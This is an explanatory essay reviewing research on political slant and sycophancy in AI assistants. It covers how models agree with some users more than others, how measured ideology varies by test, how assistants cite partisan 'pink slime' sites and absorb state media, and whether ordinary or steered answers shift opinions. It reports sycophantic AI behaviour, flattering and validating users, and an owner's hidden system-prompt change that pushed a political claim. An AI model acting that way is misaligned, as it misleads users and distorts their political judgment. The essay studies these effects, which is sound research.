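If assistants agreed equally with everyone, their effects on the two sides might roughly cancel. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, found that models agree more readily with some users than others. They took 5,376 debates from Debate.org and had a model reply to one participant at a time. Other models judged whether each reply challenged, qualified, accepted or amplified the participant's argument. The researchers counted the last two as adopting the argument.

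Most replies were not sycophantic. By the end of the conversation, 63 percent challenged the user, 16 percent qualified the argument and 21 percent adopted it. In the fifth round, models adopted the arguments of 39 percent of left-wing users, compared with 15.5 percent of right-wing users and 3.3 percent of radical-right users. Few debates lasted that long. Participants also chose their own topics and arguments, so these figures could partly reflect the quality of what they wrote.

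Elbouanani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with simulated left-wing and right-wing users who defended the same position for different reasons. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it would burden workers, and a right-wing user because it would give the state too much power. Models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to adopt the left-wing user's argument. They also favored left-wing users when opponents took part in the same conversation, so they weren't just agreeing with whoever was speaking.

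The study tested four open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, and ChatGPT or Claude might behave differently. Still, the results weaken the idea that an assistant simply mirrors its user. The models agree with some users much more than with others, and they usually push back when a right-wing user argues with them.

### Agreement, extremity and confidence

None of these tests measured how an assistant's agreement affects people. Rathje, Ye and colleagues measured this in three experiments with 3,285 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to validate the user's views, told it to question them, or gave it no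 instructions. A control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

Short conversations with the agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. The questioning chatbots had the opposite effect on both, while the chatbots without instructions had no detectable effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the questioning ones were highly biased.

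In the third experiment, some agreeable chatbots offered facts on the user's side, and others only validated the user. The one-sided facts drove the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. In the ranked-choice experiment, slanted information also had a strong effect, and a sycophantic tone had a smaller one. An assistant that never flatters its users could therefore still reinforce their opinions through the facts it selects.

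The best evidence against the worry about reinforcement is in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to a chatbot with instructions meant to imitate an ordinary assistant, or after talking to one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

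The imitation of an ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 percent expected the choices to move apart. Even the more sycophantic version left the choices no further apart than those of people who decided alone.

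Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. About 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the user, and the rest did not. People have often already thought of the reasons for their own choice, so an opposing argument may teach them more. But the decisions were mostly economic. The closest to a policy debate was about a hypothetical policy, on no party's platform, that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10 percent inflation. A committed partisan has probably already heard and rejected the other side's arguments on abortion.

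The chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their decisions by 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations. Some of that confidence was justified, since accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. On tasks without one, nobody can tell whether people had become better informed or only more confident.

### Close elections, repeated use and reinforcement

Even a small effect can decide a close election. In a state where 5 million people vote and the winner leads by 5,000, just over 2,500 people switching sides would change the result. If 8 percent of the voters consulted assistants, a net shift of about 0.6 percent of those users would be enough. A campaign that showed Chen and colleagues' paid Meta invitation to every voter would gain about 2,200 supporters for roughly $160,000, nearly enough to overturn the result.

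That comparison overstates assistants' influence, because people change their vote less easily than their answer to a policy question, and the other campaign can advertise too. The shifts would also have to favor one side, or they would cancel out.

Repeated use might turn small effects into large ones. Suppose each conversation moves a person by d points, and a fraction r of the effect survives until the next conversation. After many conversations, the total approaches

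d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r).

In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, 57 percent of the assistant's effect remained after five weeks on a scale that combined three questions about immigrants and college. If each conversation added 1 point and the effect kept fading at that rate, the total would build up to 2.3 points with one conversation every five weeks and to about 9 points with one a week.

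Those totals are based on the assumption that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely if the user has heard the arguments before. They also depend on people repeatedly returning to the same issue. Chen and colleagues, however, expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them.

Longer use might instead make assistants more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) tested models with participants' own conversation histories, which averaged 90 queries each, and found that the added context tended to make personal advice more agreeable. In Elbouanani and colleagues' simulations, models adopted a left-wing user's arguments 48 percent of the time in the first round and 82 percent in the fifth. For a radical-right user, the figure rose from 9 to 19 percent. If everyday assistants behave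 this way, months of use may reinforce the user's own views.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that heavy users were more vulnerable. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, but those people may differ from others in many ways. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed users for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* and found that sycophantic AI changed how users approached their closest relationships. This at least shows that repeated use can affect people outside the conversation. For politics, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 people, on the grounds that nobody has adequately tested either moderation or mirroring over a politically meaningful period. Until someone runs such a study, the claim that small political effects add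 up remains a plausible guess.

Reinforcement can matter even if nobody changes sides. The 1940 campaign mostly gave Erie County voters reasons to keep the choice they had already made, and a campaign that failed to do so might have lost them. An assistant may be especially good at reinforcement because people think an agreeable chatbot is unbiased and may treat its agreement as independent confirmation. It may also agree more than a friend would. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, though on personal matters, not political ones.

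Reinforcement could also help one party more than the other. If models adopt left-wing users' arguments more readily, those users will get more support for their views than right-wing users. Training can change who benefits. When Elbouanani and colleagues trained a small Qwen model further on political articles from Wikipedia, it was 13.1 percentage points more likely to adopt a left-wing user's argument than a right-wing user's. The difference disappeared when they used articles on the same subjects from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia.

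## Whose political framing the answers carry

Elbouanani and colleagues found that whether a small model favored left-wing users depended on which encyclopedia they trained it on. For a commercial assistant, the first step of the two-step flow runs from publishers, governments and developers to the model. Tracing that step requires a measure of political slant, and researchers have several that give conflicting results.

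### Measuring slant

Many studies measure a model's political bias by giving it a survey. OpinionQA, described in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, compared nine models' answers to Pew survey questions with those of the American public and at least 60 groups within it. Surveys are inexpensive and let researchers compare models with people, but people seldom ask an assistant to choose between "support" and "oppose". Rozado, in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adds that political-orientation tests have calibration biases of their own. A model's answers may also depend on who it infers is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that models' left-wing answers to questionnaires are linked to their tendency to adapt to the user.

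Political scientists place members of Congress on a scale by another method. They start with a table of who voted how and look for positions that put people who vote alike close together. In one common version, the probability of a conservative vote is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the voter's position, b is the position at which someone would be equally likely to vote either way, and a is how sharply the vote divides left from right. If a is 2 and b is 1, someone at 0 casts the conservative vote 12 percent of the time and someone at 2 does so 88 percent of the time. A model that "votes" on the same bills becomes one more row in the table.

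Researchers can also show answers to ordinary readers and ask which side the answers favor. Or they can take questions that real users typed, put them to current models and have judges classify the replies. This second method comes closest to what users see, but the result depends heavily on the judges.

### 43 models among legislators, justices and voters

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these methods, and a 2026 revision covers 43 models. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a House member voting on 1,221 bills that Congress had considered since 2007, a justice deciding 1,749 Supreme Court cases, and a voter answering 46 questions from the Cooperative Election Study, the survey Burn-Murdoch used.

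Compared with legislators, most models fell between the parties on the main partisan dimension but were more liberal than the median Democrat on a second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights. Every model was to the left of the Supreme Court justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

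Individual models' rankings also shifted with the role they were given. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models when it voted as a legislator and one of the most liberal when it answered as a voter. Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse. A ranking from any one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of how the assistants would answer a different kind of question.

This is partly because a bill's title or a case summary rarely makes clear which side is conservative. Aldahoul and colleagues measured consistency by coding each answer as +1 or −1 and taking the variance. If a share p of the answers falls on one side, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. For Supreme Court cases the median model's variance was 0.99, which corresponds to siding with one bloc 55 percent of the time and the other 45 percent. Random answers would also put a model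 near the middle of the scale, so its moderate score there is weak evidence about its politics.

The survey questions were clearer, and the models' answers were more consistent. The answers had an average variance of 0.60, about the same as for strong partisans (0.61) and below the median voter's 0.79. A variance of 0.60 corresponds to giving roughly 82 percent of answers on the same side, compared with roughly 73 percent for a variance of 0.79.

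The paper's main claim is that the models' moderate averages conceal strong positions on single issues, which offset one another. Mistral Large, for example, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Yet across all combinations of model and issue, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. In the voter survey, at least, conservative positions were too few to offset the liberal ones. The liberal tilt was greatest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On guns, immigration and taxes, most models fell between the two parties' strong supporters.

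Rewording the instructions or dropping the role-play changed the answers only moderately. But when the researchers asked models to answer "as an LLM", several refused to take a position. The survey results therefore show which side a model picks when it has to pick one, but models often don't take a side in ordinary answers.

### Replaying real questions

To get closer to ordinary answers, Aldahoul and colleagues found 1,019 political conversations in a collection of real ChatGPT chats and put each user's first political question to five newer models. Three language models then classified each new answer and ChatGPT's original one as conservative, neutral or liberal, without being told which model wrote it. The study used the majority classification for the 883 conversations where all three gave usable results.

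| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

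A model's net lean is the share of its answers judged liberal minus the share judged conservative. Every model had a net liberal lean, but the judges rated most of each model's answers neutral. The newer models differed most from the original ChatGPT on subjects such as criminal justice, racial justice and economic inequality, where most of their answers were liberal and ChatGPT's were usually neutral.

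The judges did not agree very well. Their average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance with a maximum of 1, was 0.38. If two judges each called 80 percent of answers neutral and split the rest evenly, they would agree on 66 percent by chance, and a kappa of 0.38 would mean they agreed on about 79 percent. According to the paper, the judges came from laboratories whose models were not being tested, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral made both the judges and the models that produced three of the six sets of answers. If the judges share the slant of the models they judge, they may call a mildly liberal answer neutral, which would make the table's figures too low.

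Grok gave more conservative answers than any other model, but it also gave many liberal ones, so its net figure is low. However, roughly a third of its conservative answers were replies to prompts about alternate histories involving Nazis. There were 66 of these prompts, and the judges rated Grok's replies to 59 percent of them conservative. Those replies are weak evidence of how Grok would describe a tax bill. Grok also leaned conservative on war and surveillance, but it was about as liberal as the most liberal models on criminal justice.

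### How readers see it

People noticed more slant than the judges did. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes their abstract, which reports that people, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. One widely used model leaned left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to Stanford GSB, people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions.

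The topics mostly involved trade-offs between values, on which facts alone rarely favor one side, so readers were less likely to be mistaking unwelcome facts for slant. Democrats also had little reason to invent a bias toward their own party. This is good evidence that the answers sound left-leaning to Americans, though it doesn't identify which words or omissions cause the impression.

According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), readers found Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted. In the study of replayed conversations, however, OpenAI's answers were the most balanced. Both results can be right, since the replayed ChatGPT answers came from older models and real users asked about different things.

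### What developers measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of their own. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, each topic worded in five ways from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political stance;
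- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side more fully than another;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

The GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than the earlier models GPT-4o (0.107) and o3 (0.138). Neutral questions produced little bias, and charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and code. If 3.9 percent of responses are political, as in the conversations Zu studied, up to about 1 in 400 political answers could be biased. With 18 billion messages a week, OpenAI's estimate would allow up to 1.8 million biased answers a week. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by one of Forum AI's experts, reports that those experts found material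 flaws in 90 percent of answers about the midterms. The two figures differ largely because the organizations counted different things. Forum AI's definition of a flaw included factual errors and citations of foreign state-controlled outlets as well as partisan lean.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with paired requests, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic policy and one for an essay supporting the Republican alternative. A model does well if it answers both with the same depth and quality. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Claude graded the responses. When Anthropic checked a sample with GPT-5, the two graders differed most over Llama 4. The *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite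 reply that had not done what the user asked.

An assistant that is even-handed in this sense can still have a default slant. It could write equally good essays for and against a $15 minimum wage but put poverty before job losses whenever someone asks about the policy. OpenAI's test comes closer to detecting this slant because it penalizes one-sided coverage.

Anthropic has continued to test for even-handedness, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 has a section on it. Some of its other election figures don't measure even-handedness. In one 2026 test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 helped with legitimate election requests and declined harmful ones 100 and 99.8 percent of the time, respectively. A model could score 100 percent on that test and still lean heavily to one side.

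### The shift during post-training

Aldahoul and colleagues also examined when in training the slant appears. They compared three open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. On the scale based on voters' 2022 answers, where strong Democrats averaged −3.06, two of the untuned models were close to the center and the third was between weak and strong Democrats. After tuning, all three were near −2.75. Qwen had moved 3.4 points to the left, Falcon 2.9 and Llama 1.0. Answers to the 2024 survey showed the same pattern.

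From this they conclude that post-training introduces the slant or greatly amplifies it. Amplification is the safer reading. The untuned models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, but a model that has not learned to answer surveys may look centrist because its answers are erratic. The researchers dropped a fourth model because it always chose the first option before tuning. A leaning already in the training text could therefore become visible only once tuning makes the answers coherent. The comparison also covers only three fairly small model families and none of the leading commercial assistants.

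Other evidence, however, suggests that training text alone does not explain the slant. The consultancy Dewey Square Group checked whether 153 American news and political sites let AI companies' crawlers collect their text. Center-left and highly factual outlets imposed the strictest blocks, according to KBEW 98 Country's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk*. If blocking were the main influence, models should be drifting to the right. But a block does not remove text that a company has already collected, and nobody outside the companies knows how much weight each outlet gets.

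Raters who prefer considerate answers, or rules against insulting minorities, could move a model to the left even if no one meant to favor a party. So none of this shows that developers wanted a liberal assistant.

### The sites assistants cite

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms. They recorded the models' search queries and the pages cited in more than 15,750 answers.

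About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites, and almost a fifth were to the candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's were to news sources, and it rarely cited campaigns or government. Claude searched for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on positions. Depending on the assistant, a voter might therefore read about the candidates' positions or about who was ahead.

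GPT also drew most often on the Associated Press, Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on PBS and Grok on the *New York Times*. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources when asked the same question on the same day. This is evidence against Matthews's prediction that assistants will give everyone the same picture, but it is weaker than it seems because different sites can carry the same facts and Yahoo largely republishes other outlets' stories.

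Chatbots already cite partisan groups' "pink slime" sites, which look like independent local newspapers but promote one side. For a *Politico* magazine article in September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites, asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that 12 such sites had covered. According to the article, as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 48.2 percent of 168 answers cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer mentioned that the source was partisan. ChatGPT cited them most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 percent.

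Those rates apply to questions the analysts chose because the sites covered them, so a typical voter would see such citations much less often. With 24 questions per chatbot, the middle of the ranking is also unreliable. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. The analysts thought the left-leaning sites' more frequent posting might explain this gap better than any bias in the chatbots.

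An NPR investigation the next month shows how one site's framing can reach a voter. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, found that ChatGPT cited a network of these sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) recounts an example in which NPR asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, crediting him with the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers about competitive House races, roughly half of those NPR collected.

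ChatGPT may have described McCann's plan accurately, but its answer favored him because someone had published more about him in a form that looked like news. Velez had predicted that vocal candidates would have this advantage.

Parties can gain the same advantage openly by repeating a consistent message. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots gave a more coherent version of the Republican economic message than of the Democratic one, which came out "fragmented". The researchers attributed this to how consistently each party frames an issue across its campaign material, official records and press coverage. So a model that leans left when it chooses a position can still relay the Republican message more coherently.

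### State media in the training data

Governments can publish far more than any campaign can. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced governments' influence on these models in six studies, five of them about China.

Researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for wording from articles that the Chinese government had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official app. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which was 1.64 percent of the total and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the matching documents.

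Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from this material between 3 and almost 10 percent of the time, which suggests that it was in their training data.

To test cause and effect, the team further trained an open-weight Llama model on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state-controlled news had weaker effects in the same direction. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

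Nobody can run that experiment on ChatGPT, so the team compared languages. Nine research assistants read pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same questions about China, one prompted in Chinese and the other in English, with both translated into a common language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favorable to the government 75.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for questions that were not about China. The team also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers in the local language were more favorable to the government.

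The comparison between countries is correlational, and the Llama model had seen little Chinese before the experiment, which may have made it unusually easy to influence. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone. Together they make a strong case, and the pattern persisted when the team repeated three of them with newer models. The effect is much weaker when people ask in English, and most of the American evidence on persuasion was collected in English.

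### Instructions from owners and governments

An owner can change an assistant's political framing at once by adding a line to the system prompt, without having to fill the web with articles. In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI acknowledged that someone had changed the bot's instructions to make it respond in a particular way on a political topic, and called the change unauthorized. Users noticed quickly because the replies were out of place. An instruction to mention inflation a little earlier in answers about the economy would be much harder to spot.

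Instructions can reduce slant too. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, readers found the answers more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

The main developers now say they aim for neutrality. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and should be objective by default, with the user in control. Anthropic instructs Claude to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to use neutral terms. According to Fortune, Anthropic also asks Claude to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a view well enough that people who hold it would recognize it as their own. These policies restrict the opinions an assistant volunteers more than the facts it selects. OpenAI's bias test excluded web search, even though web search is how the Kalamazoo Beacon got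 into ChatGPT's answers.

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against "woke" AI in the federal government. It told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its idea of neutrality is itself political, since it gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to avoid. The order covers only government purchases, but the same companies also offer assistants to the public. In October, Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that it was still unclear how companies could comply. Hall made a similar point in *AI's Political Architecture*, adding that without better tools, tech executives effectively decide the politics of their own models. In December the White House budget office issued guidance that relies mainly on contract terms and on documents that vendors must supply.

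### How much of the framing is the assistant's own

How much of an answer's framing comes from its sources and how much from the assistant depends on the question. For a House race with little coverage, an assistant relies almost entirely on what it finds, so most of the framing comes from whoever published the most. The assistant's own contribution is its choice of pages, which differs greatly between GPT and Claude. On a long-running national dispute such as healthcare, the model has already learned arguments from every side, and post-training probably influences which ones it puts first more than any single source does. The framing that the model contributes in these cases usually leans left, although the judges in the replay test could not detect it in most answers.

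ChatGPT's answer about McCann reflected both an unknown publisher's selection of facts and OpenAI's choices about search and ranking. A reader who followed the citation would have found what looked like a local newspaper. None of these studies compared the slant of answers to the same political questions with web search on and off, which would show how much publishers and OpenAI each contribute.

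## Whether ordinary answers change users' opinions

Judges rated most ordinary answers neutral even though the average leans left, so the slant may be too weak to influence anyone. Three experiments have tested this. Two found small shifts to the left, and the third, which also tested steered assistants, found none from ordinary conversation.

### Conversations about Biden and Trump

The earliest of the three studies took place before the 2024 presidential election, while voters still expected Joe Biden to face Donald Trump. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered voters, 695 of whom had a five-exchange conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Llama 3. The researchers told the models to discuss Biden's and Trump's policies but did not tell them to persuade anyone. Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100 points between the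 two candidates to show how far they leaned toward each.

Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. It rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among people who had been exactly neutral. It stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters, who had little room to raise it.

The paper gives more prominence to a larger number, the growth in Biden's lead among participants from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, a swing large enough to decide most presidential elections. But this measure counts anyone above 50 as a whole vote for Biden, so a neutral participant who moved from 50 to 51 added as much to his lead as one who moved from 50 to 90. The average shift of 1.6 points is a better guide to how much opinions changed.

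Writing about politics can itself make people surer of their views, as one participant pointed out, so the other 240 people wrote down their thoughts on political questions without an assistant. People who had talked to an assistant moved 1.5 to 2.3 points further toward Biden than this control group, depending on the model, and all three differences were statistically significant. Potter and colleagues describe the control group as additional data. If they recruited it after the main experiment, the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one, although the two groups had similar backgrounds and initial views.

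The researchers also had Claude 3 rate the assistants' replies to check whether their slant showed up in the conversations. All three models favored Biden whichever candidate the user supported, Llama the most and GPT-4 the least. Neutral participants moved toward Biden in the same order, reaching 57.0 with Llama and not changing significantly with GPT-4. Trump supporters, however, moved only 0.8 points with Llama, compared with 3.3 with GPT-4. Some complained of left-wing bias and came away liking Biden less, while one who thought the assistant was unbiased praised it for making valid points against Biden's record on immigration and the economy. A mild slant may therefore persuade opponents more than a strong one, though the researchers made these comparisons between small groups after seeing the results.

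Participants answered the same question twice within minutes, so they could have guessed what the researchers were looking for, a limitation Potter and colleagues acknowledge. The models are also more than two years old. Still, preferences between two such familiar candidates are among the hardest in politics to shift, so even a 2-point shift is surprising.

### Summaries of two historical events

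People also pick up political ideas from answers that aren't about current politics. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans, using two episodes from US history. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the Third World Liberation Front, a coalition of student groups whose protests in 1968 led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

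Each participant read about both events in one of four versions:

- text from Wikipedia;
- a default summary by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher;
- a GPT-4o summary with a liberal framing;
- a GPT-4o summary with a conservative framing.

To produce the liberal and conservative summaries, the researchers gave the model survey answers typical of each side and had it write from that perspective. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each one, participants answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

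Readers of the default summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. The 0.1-point difference was very small (Cohen's d = 0.14) but statistically significant. The liberal version raised the average by 0.21 points (d = 0.28), and the conservative version lowered it by 0.11 (d = −0.13). The default summaries, which were accurate and not deliberately slanted, therefore had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones.

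The effect of the default summaries was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, which may be because the groups were too small. With about 478 readers per version, the margin of error on the overall difference is nearly 0.1 points, so an effect of 0.1 is barely significant. Within a third of the sample, the margin would be roughly 0.16, and the same effect would usually not be significant. But Shu and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, and found moderate support for no effect in each group. If the effect were zero in all three groups, the overall difference would be due to chance. The experiment is therefore suggestive evidence that ordinary summaries influence readers, and a repeat with more people could easily overturn the result.

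The liberal version moved all three groups by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points, while the conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. The researchers suggest, as one explanation, that GPT-4o wrote a less convincing conservative summary because the instruction conflicted with its own leaning.

### Slant or clarity

The GPT-4o summaries differed from Wikipedia in readability as well as politics. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), by the same team, reports that participants in this experiment who read the default summaries answered more factual questions correctly than those who read Wikipedia. The effect (d = 0.48) was more than three times the effect on opinion. The summaries had shorter sentences and scored better on standard measures of readability. The researchers had also edited the Wikipedia articles to match the summaries in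 length, which may have made them read less smoothly.

Clearer writing could have moved opinions without any slant. Both events were protests by people with grievances, and a reader who takes in more of the protesters' story may sympathize with them more. But readers of the conservative version remembered at least as much as readers of the default version, and their opinions moved the other way. So framing evidently matters in these texts, even if clarity explains some of the default summaries' small effect.

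The choice of two left-wing protests also limits the result. Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize a wider range of events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. They found that its default framing of these events was usually liberal too, even with a simpler instruction that did not mention a historian. But they did not show those summaries to readers.

Half the participants learned whether their text came from an AI or from people. The published results on opinion combine the two halves, so they don't show whether knowing the source made a difference.

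### The same models with and without instructions

The third experiment compared ordinary answers and steered ones directly. Aldahoul and colleagues used their measurements of models' positions to choose models for an experiment with 1,523 people, recruited through Prolific, and four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Each person answered a policy question on each topic. For each question, chance determined which of six conditions they were in:

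- no conversation;
- a conversation with a model told to present both sides;
- an ordinary conversation with a model measured as conservative on that topic;
- an ordinary conversation with a model measured as liberal on it;
- a conversation with a conservative model told to argue its side;
- a conversation with a liberal model told to argue its side.

The conversations lasted at least three minutes. The chat window displayed suggested requests, such as an explanation of the proposal or a list of pros and cons. Participants could not see the instructions to argue a side, so a steered assistant looked the same to them as any other.

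The main measure compares the choices of people who talked to a conservative model with those of people who talked to a liberal one. If ordinary answers carry a model's politics to its users, the first group should choose the conservative option more often, but it did not. The odds ratio was 0.98, with a 95 percent range of 0.82 to 1.17, where 1 means no difference. The researchers had planned to stop recruiting at 1,500 people if more data had little chance of changing the result, and they did so because the calculated chance was practically zero.

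Telling a model to argue its side raised the share of people who chose that side by 10.6 percentage points compared with ordinary conversation. Both liberal and conservative models could do this. This is the strongest evidence for treating steered and ordinary assistants separately, because only the instruction differed, while the participants, topics and chat window were the same.

The paper's abstract also reports that people shifted toward the model's position by 3.5 points on average. That figure combines a large effect from steered conversations with a null effect from ordinary ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of simply talking to an AI assistant about politics.

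People moved about 6 points less when the model argued against their own party. The researchers treat this result with caution because they had expected party to make no difference, and the difference in their pilot was in the opposite direction. Trust in AI, familiarity with it, interest in politics and the number of news sources people followed made no reliable difference.

### Why the earlier version found an effect

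An earlier version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion, and its title called language models persuasive even in informational contexts. It reported an experiment from early 2025 in which 1,500 people answered four policy questions each, some with a chatbot beside the question. Although nobody had told the chatbots to argue a side, people who had a chatbot were 5 percentage points more likely to give the answer the model itself had given when surveyed.

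The second experiment is more reliable than the first because of how it paired models with questions. In the first, each question always came with the same model, and so with the same "model's answer". GPT-4o, for example, handled both gun questions and favored banning assault rifles. Anything about the conversation that moved people toward that answer would count as persuasion by the model, including having longer to think. People with a chatbot spent about 225 seconds on a question, compared with 16 seconds for those without one. In the second experiment, both conservative and liberal models discussed every topic, so comparing them cancels out any effect that a conversation with either would have.

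The choice of models was also a problem. The two immigration questions used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and the two policing questions used Mistral Nemo. These topics showed the largest effects, of 7 and 8 points, but the later version excludes both models, along with two others, from its scores by issue because of excessive refusals, instability or bias from the order of the options. When the researchers shuffled the options on the 2022 voter survey, Llama's answers agreed with each other no better than chance. Llama had no stable position to pass on, so if people who chatted with it became more likely to support more border spending, something else in the conversation probably caused the shift.

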